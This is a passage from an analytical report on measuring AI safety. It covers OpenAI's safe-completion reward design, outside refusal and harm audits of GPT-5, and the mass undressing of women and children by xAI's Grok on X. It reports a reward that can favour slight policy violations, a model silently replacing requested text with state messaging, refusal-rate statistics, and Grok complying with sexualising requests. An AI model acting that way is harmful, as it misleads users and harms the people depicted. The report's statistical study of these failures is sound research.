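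The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and OpenAI adjusts it towards those that earn a higher reward. Separate models score each answer for helpfulness (h) and safety (s), both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

r = h × s

A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little because it is unhelpful. Suppose someone asks how thieves steal cars. With invented scores, the rewards might look like this:

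| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Broad overview of known methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The last row shows a possible weakness. An answer that slightly violates the policy can score higher than the best fully safe answer, because the extra helpfulness outweighs the safety deduction. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

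### OpenAI's results

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the experimental pair shared a design and training recipe and were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT conversations, four times each. A grading model then decided whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy.

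GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts, whose purpose was unclear, and by 10 points on malicious ones. But the two models also differ in design, data and general ability, so only the comparison between the two experimental models isolates the effect of the training method. In that comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. The model trained this way did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably mild. A reward that sometimes favours small violations could explain this.

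Safe-completion training also raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from how helpfulness is defined, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal that adds safety advice scores at least 2, even if the user gets none of the help they wanted.

A yes-or-no safety score treats minor and severe failures alike, so Yuan and colleagues also had a model rate the severity of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high. The rating combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. An answer that could cause moderate harm is rated low if the harm is unlikely and moderate otherwise. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts overall, so its lower percentage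 isn't simply the result of making more trivial mistakes.

The yes-or-no scores depend on OpenAI's policy, which it had just loosened on illegal activity. The severity ratings partly avoid this problem because the rating model did not see the policy, but the policy still determined which answers counted as unsafe. Human reviewers provided a better check. They rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without seeing the policy or knowing which model wrote each answer, and judged 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. For the experimental pair, the figures were 90% with safe-completion training and 87% with refusal training. So the improvement on illegal activity doesn't seem to come only from OpenAI's definitions, although the part due to the training method is small.

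### Fewer refusals on Wikipedia articles

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals from outside OpenAI. Its system, AI Watchman, asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues, from gun policy to the persecution of the Uyghurs. The text of each article stays fixed, so edits to Wikipedia can't change the refusal rate. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. GPT-5's rate was lower on almost all topics. The chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

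Dai and colleagues read this as confirmation that GPT-5 refuses less, as OpenAI had announced. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the article's length as a reason, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates are roughly 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5. Length may not always have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 cited it when refusing the article on the Uyghurs but repeated longer articles in more than 380 other instances. Still, much of the decline may have occurred because GPT-5 was more likely to repeat long texts, and may have little to do with content policy.

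AI Watchman also can't show whether GPT-5 did what the user asked in the remaining cases. It detects refusals by looking for error codes and set phrases such as "I can't repeat", so it doesn't count a refusal if a model summarises an article, removes the violent parts or stops halfway without saying so. In an extreme example, Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it instead wrote that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Training a model to give partial answers will therefore lower its measured refusal rate even if users get no more of what they asked for.

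The two-week schedule did reveal changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In early September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, but that was only two articles out of ten, and AI Watchman normally sends each article once per round. After GPT-4.1 also began refusing more articles on abortion, Dai and colleagues sent it several of them 100 times each. It refused "Abortion" 88 times and "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, 75 times. A single run can therefore miss an article that the model refuses three times out of four. But repeating runs is expensive, since one round with GPT-5 cost $150 to $210.

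### The 120 prompts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online harm, published a comparison of GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o on 14 October 2025. It sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. According to Quinn, in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53%) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43%). CCDH blamed safe completions. According to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025), CCDH claimed that the new method prevents unsafe answers less effectively than refusals did, and called on European regulators to step in.

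With 120 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction at the usual 95% confidence level. If CCDH had given each model a different random set of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

√[(0.525 × 0.475 + 0.433 × 0.567) / 120] ≈ 0.064

The 95% interval for the 9.2-point gap would then run from about −3 to +22 points, so GPT-5 might have been much worse than GPT-4o or slightly better.

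But both models got the same prompts, so what matters is how many of those prompts had different outcomes. GPT-5's 11 additional harmful answers could mean that it did worse on 11 prompts and better on none, or worse on 36 and better on 25. McNemar's test gives very different results in these cases:

| Only GPT-5 harmful | Only GPT-4o harmful | p |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 7 | 0.043 |
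| 19 | 8 | 0.052 |
| 36 | 25 | 0.20 |

All four rows fit the published totals. The result is statistically significant at the conventional threshold only if GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on no more than seven prompts. Quinn reports that GPT-5 answered some prompts that GPT-4o had refused, but those examples don't show how many prompts GPT-5 did better on. A table of paired outcomes would show that number without disclosing the prompts.

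Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in a model's replies, and many of the 120 single answers might come out differently on a second attempt. Professional testers in the study by Ford and colleagues also got more harmful replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which gives CCDH some independent support, though the size of that increase was doubtful too. GPT-5 probably did answer more prompts of this kind in ways that CCDH would call harmful, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

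CCDH's other studies show why matched prompts are needed. Its August 2025 study, *Fake Friend*, used 60 prompts written for three invented 13-year-olds and repeated each one 20 times. Commbox's *Fake friend* reports 638 harmful answers out of 1,200. The study tested GPT-4o (CCDH, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*). In November 2026, CCDH published a study of ChatGPT's safeguards for children. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports that simple bypass techniques doubled the share of harmful answers, and Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that researchers had disguised the risky prompts.

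| CCDH study | System | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | 53% |
| October 2025 | GPT-4o | 43% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 53% |
| November 2026 | ChatGPT with simulated child users | 41% |
| November 2026, disguised prompts | ChatGPT with simulated child users | 82% |

GPT-4o's August and October scores differ by about as much as GPT-4o's and GPT-5's scores did in October. Anyone who compared GPT-4o's August score with GPT-5's October score would therefore conclude that nothing had changed.

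### How both can be right

OpenAI and CCDH mostly measured different things. Two thirds of the prompts in OpenAI's paper concerned illegal activity, and the rest fell under erotic content, hate and sensitive information. The paper had no category for self-harm or eating disorders, which made up much of CCDH's test. A model can become safer on questions about weapons while becoming less safe on questions about dieting. The models also differed, since OpenAI compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 and CCDH compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

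OpenAI and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Patient Safety Learning, an organisation that campaigns for safer health care, describes a prompt that asked for a fictionalised suicide note addressed to parents. GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 wrote it. The request could come from a novelist, but a suicidal teenager could use the same text. CCDH also objected to answers that put a warning beside the dangerous information, calling the warnings a token gesture. OpenAI's method treats an answer as safe if it stays general enough, so CCDH can judge a partial answer harmful even when OpenAI's method rates it safe.

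In CCDH's starkest result, GPT-5 encouraged users to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. That gap is far too large to be chance. Part of it may come from training, because OpenAI rewards a model for adding constructive alternatives to a refusal. GPT-5's reply about the fireworks, for example, ended with a list of ways it could still help. OpenAI counts such offers as helpful, while CCDH sees them as a way to keep vulnerable people talking. An offer to help find a counsellor and an offer to make a diet stricter both continue the conversation, so the 99% figure alone doesn't show that GPT-5 was more dangerous.

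Partial or hedged answers also caused most of the disagreement between the two judges in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give more answers of roughly this kind, which made harm harder to measure consistently just as outsiders wanted to know whether it had increased. Testers could help by having several judges with different standards label the same answers, and by publishing the labels. They could also score refusal and harm separately, as the ADL, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, does in its own tests.

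Results can also depend on whether a study tests the model through the app or the API. AI Watchman uses the API, which lacks some of the protections in the ChatGPT app. The Center for Countering Digital Hate used both in its earlier study, holding conversations through accounts for the invented teenagers and then running the repetitions through the API (*Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude both ways and treated the difference in results as the protection that the app adds.

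None of these results supports CCDH's claim that safe completions caused the increase. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training. Comparing OpenAI's experimental pair could test this claim, but Yuan and colleagues didn't report results for self-harm. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a third option, a method that keeps a model's existing line between answering and refusing but makes the refusals more constructive. A test on self-harm prompts could compare this method with partial answers and bare refusals.

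### OpenAI's later figures and its reply to critics

By the time CCDH published, OpenAI had a newer version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the version of 15 August 2025 with that of 3 October on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Its score is the share of answers that do not break the relevant policy. Converted into failures, the results are:

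| Type of jailbreak prompt | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit and non-violent crime | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Violence | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Sexual content | 4.6% | 3.1% |

Failures fell in all four categories, by between a third and almost a half. This is some evidence that OpenAI could make the model harder to misuse while keeping safe completions. But the score counts a refusal and a safe partial answer as equally good, and it counts every violation the same regardless of severity, so it can't extend the paper's severity ratings. It also can't settle the dispute with CCDH, because none of the four categories covers self-harm.

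OpenAI can often object that critics tested an unfinished or outdated product. It did so in October 2026, when Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews media for families, rated the new ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that most of the testing may have ended before parental controls were fully active. That timing could explain why parents received so few alerts.

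That explanation fits another finding less well. According to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, three child psychiatrists decided that 201 of Common Sense Media's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis response. ChatGPT gave a hotline number for 33% of these before the teen version arrived and for 23% afterwards. With 201 prompts, even the unpaired calculation gives a fall of between 1 and 19 points. Common Sense Media avoided some of the weaknesses of CCDH's test by using the app and by having clinicians decide in advance which prompts needed a crisis response. It is also easier to agree on whether an answer lacks a phone number than on whether it is harmful.

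### From answers to harm

All these tests measure how the model behaves, which is one step in the chain from rule to harm. OpenAI's paper also shows that people do ask such questions, because its prompts came from real users. But Yuan and colleagues selected prompts related to safety and generated new answers for the study, so their results don't show how common harmful answers are in ordinary use, or what the original users did with the answers they got. If the Wall Street Journal report behind The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* is right, some real users did get dangerous answers, but that report doesn't establish that anyone was hurt.

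CCDH's prompts are further from actual use, since its researchers wrote them. The tests also can't measure a possible benefit of partial answers. A teenager who gets a bare refusal may close the app and search elsewhere, while one who gets a careful reply may read the advice in it. But that reply may contain the detail the teenager was looking for. To find out which happens more often, someone would have to compare what users did after each kind of reply.

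## Grok's image editing on X, December 2025 to January 2026

GPT-5 answers each user in private, so outsiders can test it but can't see most of what it writes. Grok, xAI's chatbot, also has a public account on X, Elon Musk's social network. A user can reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok posts the result in the same thread. Around New Year 2026, users asked Grok in enormous numbers to undress women and children in photos. Because the results were public, researchers could count them instead of writing test prompts. The pictures were also much closer to actual harm than test answers are, because a woman could find an undressed version of herself under her own post, where her colleagues could see it too.

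### The sequence by date

Grok could undress people in images months before December 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind fake intimate images, cites a May 2025 article by the news site 404 Media about Grok removing women's clothes in public on X. In July, according to Mondaq, xAI launched an image generator called Grok Imagine. In August the company added "Spicy Mode", which allowed adult content, including full nudity, on Grok's own website. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, says that users increasingly asked Grok's account on X to undress people, and that this escalated throughout December.

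X then gave users a button for editing any photo on the platform. An AFP story in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni* dates the button to just before Christmas, while Newswav dates it to 29 December. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, reports that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

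On 9 January (8 January in the New York Times's account), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. TechSpot reported that this only stopped free users from making requests in public replies. The editing feature still worked on X's desktop site and in its app. On 14 January, X announced that users, including subscribers, could no longer use Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. According to DW, X also said it would block all users from making such images with Grok on X in places where they are illegal.

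### A new feature or a looser rule?

There is little sign that xAI or X rewrote a rule in December to permit undressing people in images. X said its content rules apply to AI-generated material however a user produces it, and on 3 January Musk said that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards". That wording suggests a problem with filters, but Grok's posts are machine-written and may not reflect what xAI's engineers had found. Better evidence comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, whose *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) states that the companies launched the image tool without proper safeguards. Most likely,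 X made editing much easier and had no filter that would stop the obvious misuse, though an unannounced change to Grok's instructions remains possible.

The one clear permission, Spicy Mode, came earlier and applied to a different product. It can't have started the undressing on X, because 404 Media had described public undressing there in May, three months before Spicy Mode. Requests on X did increase after August, and someone who believes the slope claim could argue that Spicy Mode contributed to this by attracting users who wanted sexual images or making xAI more relaxed about them.

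The May article also makes it doubtful that the policy loosened in December, since Grok apparently already complied with requests to undress people. Matched prompts from November and January could have settled this, but the published counts can't because they leave out the requests Grok refused. The January restrictions are a clearer case of a policy change, but they tightened the policy.

### Counting the pictures

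Conger and colleagues got their totals from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many. To estimate how many were sexualised, the reporters ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and the other to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

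CCDH, the campaign group behind the 120-prompt test of GPT-5, used a longer period and a broader definition. According to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026), it drew a random sample of 20,000 from more than 4.6 million images that Grok had posted publicly, and used AI to help classify them. An image counted as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. In the sample, 12,995 images were sexualised, and 101 of those probably showed children. Each sampled image stands for about 231 on X, so

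12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 × 231 ≈ 23,300 sexualised images of children

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reports a third count, which started earlier. AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January and used a Google model to describe them.

| Count | Dates | What counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
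| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

The researcher Genevieve Oh got an even higher figure, 85%, according to TechSpot. Sampling error can't explain such differences, since it is less than one percentage point either way for a random sample of 20,000. The estimates used different dates, definitions and classifiers. Bouchaud confirmed his percentages by examining 100 images by hand, but a sample that small can only confirm the 53% figure to within about 10 percentage points. It seems safe to say that roughly half of the images were sexualised, but the evidence doesn't support a more exact figure.

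None of the counts measured consent. If an adult asked Grok to put her own photo in a bikini, the image would count as sexualised in CCDH's sample, and so would an image of Musk in a bikini. Indirect evidence suggests that requests to edit one's own photo were rare. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that 95% were replies. In 97.5% of cases, the person mentioning Grok was replying to a post that someone else had written. But only about a quarter of the mentions asked for images, so the figure for image requests could be somewhat different.

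### How many images of children?

The estimate of about 23,000 images of children is based on 101 images in a sample. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, which here is about 10. The 95% confidence interval is then 81 to 121 images in the sample, or about 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The 3 million figure has a sampling error of only about 30,000 either way because it is based on thousands of sampled images.

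Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, not its lower end. The description also changes the category, since CCDH's definition includes a child edited into swimwear, which not every country's law would treat as abuse material.

Classification errors could matter more than sampling error. When only one image in 200 belongs to a category, even a tiny rate of false alarms among the other 199 can produce many of the flagged images. The standard correction is

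true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of real cases that the classifier catches. The flagged share is 101 out of 20,000, or 0.505%. With invented error rates, the correction gives these totals:

| Real cases caught | Other images wrongly flagged | Implied total on X |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23,300 |
| 80% | 0% | 29,200 |
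| 100% | 0.1% | 18,700 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 23,400 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 6,100 |

People who check every flagged image can remove most false alarms, but they won't find the images the classifier missed. They also have to guess ages. The women in Bouchaud's data had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many pictures showed someone who looked close to 18.

Bouchaud's own search gives a lower rate. The Google model flagged 2% of his images as showing someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexualised. He checked these by hand and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of his images, compared with CCDH's 0.5%, a gap too large to be chance. But he counted only girls and young women in minimal attire, while CCDH included boys and sexual poses, and most of his dates fell before the peak. At his rate, all 4.6 million images would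 include about 7,000 of this kind. Grok almost certainly posted thousands of sexualised images of children, and it may well have posted more than 20,000.

All these figures cover only what Grok's account posted publicly on X. They omit anything people made privately in the Grok app or on its website, and may omit posts deleted before the researchers collected them.

### A bound without a full baseline

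Measuring the increase requires knowing how many sexualised images Grok posted before the surge. The New York Times counted the earlier images but did not classify them. Assuming that every earlier image was sexualised still gives a minimum estimate of the increase.

Let q be the unknown share of the earlier images that were sexualised. The baseline covers nine days and CCDH's estimate covers eleven, so the baseline has to be scaled up:

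increase = 3.0 million − (11/9) × q × 311,762

If q is 0, the increase is the full 3.0 million. If q is 1, meaning every earlier image was sexualised, the second term is about 381,000 and the increase is about 2.6 million. The value of q can therefore change the answer by less than 13%, because there were so few earlier images of any kind.

The nine-day baseline (22 to 30 December) and CCDH's eleven-day period, which starts on 29 December, overlap by two days. If the surge had already begun on those days, they make the baseline too high and the calculated increase too low, which is the safer error for a minimum estimate. Using only the New York Times's figures avoids the problem, because its two nine-day periods don't overlap. Subtracting all 311,762 images in the earlier period from its figure of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in the later one leaves an increase of about 1.5 million.

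The calculation assumes that without the surge Grok would have kept posting at its December rate. This is doubtful because requests were already rising and people have more free time over the holidays. But the conclusion holds even if the assumption is badly wrong. If ordinary use had doubled on 29 December and every resulting image had been sexualised, the increase would still be 2.2 million.

The same method fails for images of children. In the worst case, all 381,000 earlier images were sexualised images of children, far more than the 23,000 from the surge, so the calculation can't show that the number rose. A more reasonable upper limit is 2%, the share of images in which Bouchaud found people aged 18 or under, in any kind of picture. That would put the baseline at no more than about 7,600 and the increase at about 16,000 or more. This limit isn't a true baseline, because some of Bouchaud's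 images date from after Musk's post. Without an increase, though, about 6% of the earlier images would have had to be sexualised images of children, twelve times the share CCDH found during the surge.

### Feature, filters or publicity?

An interrupted time series is the usual way to study a change with a known date when there is no comparison group. The analyst counts the outcome at regular intervals, fits a line to the counts from before the change, and extends that line to estimate what would have happened without the change. The analyst then compares the level and slope of the later counts with the extended line.

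Suppose complaints about an invented chatbot ran at 20, 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30 a week before its maker loosened a rule, and at 45, 50 and 55 afterwards. The old trend predicts 32, 34 and 36 for the last three weeks. The level therefore jumped by 13 complaints, and the weekly growth rose from 2 to 5. Comparing only the averages before and after would have blamed the new rule for growth that was already under way. In symbols, the model is

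Y = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Y is the count in period t, T is the first period after the change, and D is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The old trend is a + b·t, c measures the jump in level, and d measures the change in slope. Counts from neighbouring days tend to be similar, so the result will look more certain than it is unless the analyst allows for that.

The New York Times published a chart of Grok's daily image counts. An analysis of such counts with a break at 31 December would show a huge jump. But it would attribute the whole jump to whatever happened on that date, and too much else happened that week for the attribution to be reliable. If X added the button on 29 December, only two days of data separate the button from Musk's post, which is too few to establish a trend.

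CCDH's total for eleven days exceeds the New York Times's total for the last nine of them by 120,000 to 220,000 images. If both totals count the same thing, Grok posted between 60,000 and 110,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, compared with 13,000 to 27,000 a day in the week before. Use would then have multiplied before Musk posted anything, which would suggest that the button caused the increase. But the difference between two rounded totals from different organisations is weak evidence, and if AFP is right that the button appeared just before Christmas, the rise on 29 December needs another explanation.

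Even perfect daily counts might not show how many images each cause produced. Suppose the button alone would have led to 500,000 images and Musk's post alone to 300,000, but together they led to 4.4 million. The other 3.6 million required both, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Musk showed a vast audience what Grok would produce, and the button let people make such images with very little effort. Press coverage in early January probably added to the publicity and reached some people who wanted to try it.

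The filters' effect is harder still to measure, because nobody outside the companies knows when they changed. They may have been equally permissive since May. If so, they can't explain why the surge came in late December, but they can explain why it was possible, since a filter that blocked edits that undress people would have stopped most of these images however many people asked for them. A permissive policy can therefore do little visible harm for months, then a great deal once a new feature or a famous user brings more people to the tool. Someone who found few such images in the summer and concluded that Grok's filters were safe enough would have been wrong.

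### After the restrictions

The January restrictions provide somewhat better evidence about filters. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. The number of images also fell. Paying users made 22% of the images before the 9 January limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If they kept making images at the same rate, the limit cut the total by more than three quarters.

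Oddly, the share fell before X announced its wider restriction on 14 January. X may have tightened the filters before announcing it, which is how AI Forensics interprets the figures, or paying users may have asked for different things.

Interest may also have been fading. To rule that out, researchers would need to know how many people still asked for such images and got nothing, and only the companies have those records. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis after the mid-January change, so people were evidently still asking. But Grok did put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Depending on its threshold, a classifier could leave out such pictures even though they were just as unwelcome to the women in them. Enforcement also had gaps at first. Matthews (2026), in the Washington Times, reported that staff at The Verge could still undress people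 with the editing tool on 15 January.

The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, far more explicit than the images on X. Some showed politicians, and some showed people the researchers suspected were minors. These conversations can't be used to estimate prevalence, but they show that a fall on X was not a fall across all of xAI's products. Nobody outside xAI can tell from these data whether people blocked on X moved to the app (displacement).

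By June the situation on X had apparently improved further. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarises a WIRED investigation in which researchers said the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people. Users of Reddit and of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, which is further evidence that people still wanted these images after they became harder to make. Explicit videos of apparently invented women continued to appear.

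### What regulators had found by late 2026

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was the first to reach a conclusion. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), his report of 11 June, found that the companies had broken federal privacy law by using people's personal information for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies disagreed. They had added several layers of safeguards by then, but Dufresne found that they had not shown that these worked, and he left the case unresolved. FIPA (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies refused his recommendation to suspend the tool and that he couldn't force them. He also said that there were fewer sexualised deepfakes on X, but that they had not disappeared.

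X and xAI promised quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the safeguards work. If those reports include the numbers of both attempts and images, readers could tell whether a drop in images came from better filters or declining interest, which they can't tell from the public counts.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. It then planned an audit for February and March in which its staff would test X, and Grok on X, using accounts it controlled. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that by 14 October it had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued even a provisional finding. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could reach pornography on X without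 completing an age check. X fixed this fault, which had no direct connection with the Grok reports.

The European Commission ordered X in January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. Its investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote in early December. AI Forensics notes that the Act covers Grok on X but not Grok's own app and website. British and European regulators were therefore examining the service where sexualised images had fallen sharply, and had less power over the app and website, where the most explicit images remained. The EU partly closed that gap on 2 December 2026, when its ban on AI undressing tools took effect for any such system on the European market.

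## Deepfake forums after a law and a shutdown in 2025

Researchers who counted Grok's images had no comparison group, so they could only roughly bound what would have happened without the surge. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025) did build one for deepfake pornography, meaning fake sexual images and videos of real people. It estimated how much people would have posted on three websites if Congress had not moved to ban such material and a notorious site for it had not closed. Both events tightened restrictions, and neither involved an AI developer. But the study is the clearest attempt so far to build a counterfactual for AI misuse, and anyone studying a loosening would face the same problems.

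### The vote and the shutdown

MrDeepfakes was a website where people shared deepfake pornography, mostly of famous women. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites research that found 43,000 videos there in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. The Senate had already passed it, and President Trump had indicated he would sign it. On 5 May MrDeepfakes announced that it had closed for good because a "critical service provider" had cut it off. Nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure.

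Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one intervention and asked whether people then posted fewer deepfakes elsewhere. They had reason to expect that people would move to other sites. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* reports that many members of Reddit's deepfakes forum moved to MrDeepfakes after Reddit banned the forum in February 2018.

The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025, including 23 after the vote. One of the three sites is 4chan, an anonymous message board. The others are large pornography sites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call Website A and Website B, to avoid sending them visitors. Each site has separate sections for different kinds of pornography, so the sections without deepfakes could serve as the comparison group. The researchers counted posts per week. On Websites A and B, where users have accounts, they also counted newly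 active contributors, meaning people who posted after at least two months of not posting.

### How a synthetic control works

A synthetic control compares the deepfake section with a weighted average of the other sections, with the weights chosen to match the deepfake section's past as closely as possible. A simple average would mislead if the deepfake section had already been growing faster than the others. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) explains the method.

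An analyst starts by choosing comparison sections that the intervention should not have affected. In this invented example there are two of them, X and Y:

| Posts per week | Deepfake section | Section X | Section Y | Half X plus half Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 100 | 60 | 140 | 100 |
| Two weeks before | 110 | 80 | 140 | 110 |
| One week before | 120 | 100 | 140 | 120 |
| First week after | 170 | 110 | 150 | 130 |
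| Second week after | 190 | 120 | 140 | 130 |

Neither X nor Y resembles the deepfake section, but an equal mix of the two matches it exactly before the intervention. The analyst keeps those weights and applies them to the later weeks. The mix predicts 130 posts in each, so the estimated effect is 40 extra posts in the first week and 60 in the second, or 50 a week on average. In general, with weights w and weekly posts Y,

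predicted posts = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wⱼYⱼ

estimated effect = actual posts − predicted posts

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the prediction stays within the range of the comparison sections. A computer searches for the weights that leave the smallest gaps before the intervention. If even the best mix fits badly, Abadie advises against using the method. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro dropped two sets of contributor counts from Website B for that reason.

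Some gap would open after almost any date by chance. To judge whether this one is unusual, the analyst pretends that the intervention hit section X instead, builds a synthetic control for X, and measures its gap. Repeating this for every comparison section produces a set of "placebo" effects. Sections that were hard to match beforehand tend to show large gaps afterwards too, so the study compared ratios:

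ratio = average squared gap after / average squared gap before

The p-value is the share of all sections, including the real one, whose ratio is at least as large as the real one's.

### Results on the three sites

| Site and section | What the researchers counted | Average weekly difference | Rank of ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |
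| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111.2 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11.1 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

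As a share of average weekly posts over the study period, the increase is about a third on 4chan's request board, about half in Website A's deepfake section, and just over a tenth in Website B's "AI-generated" section.

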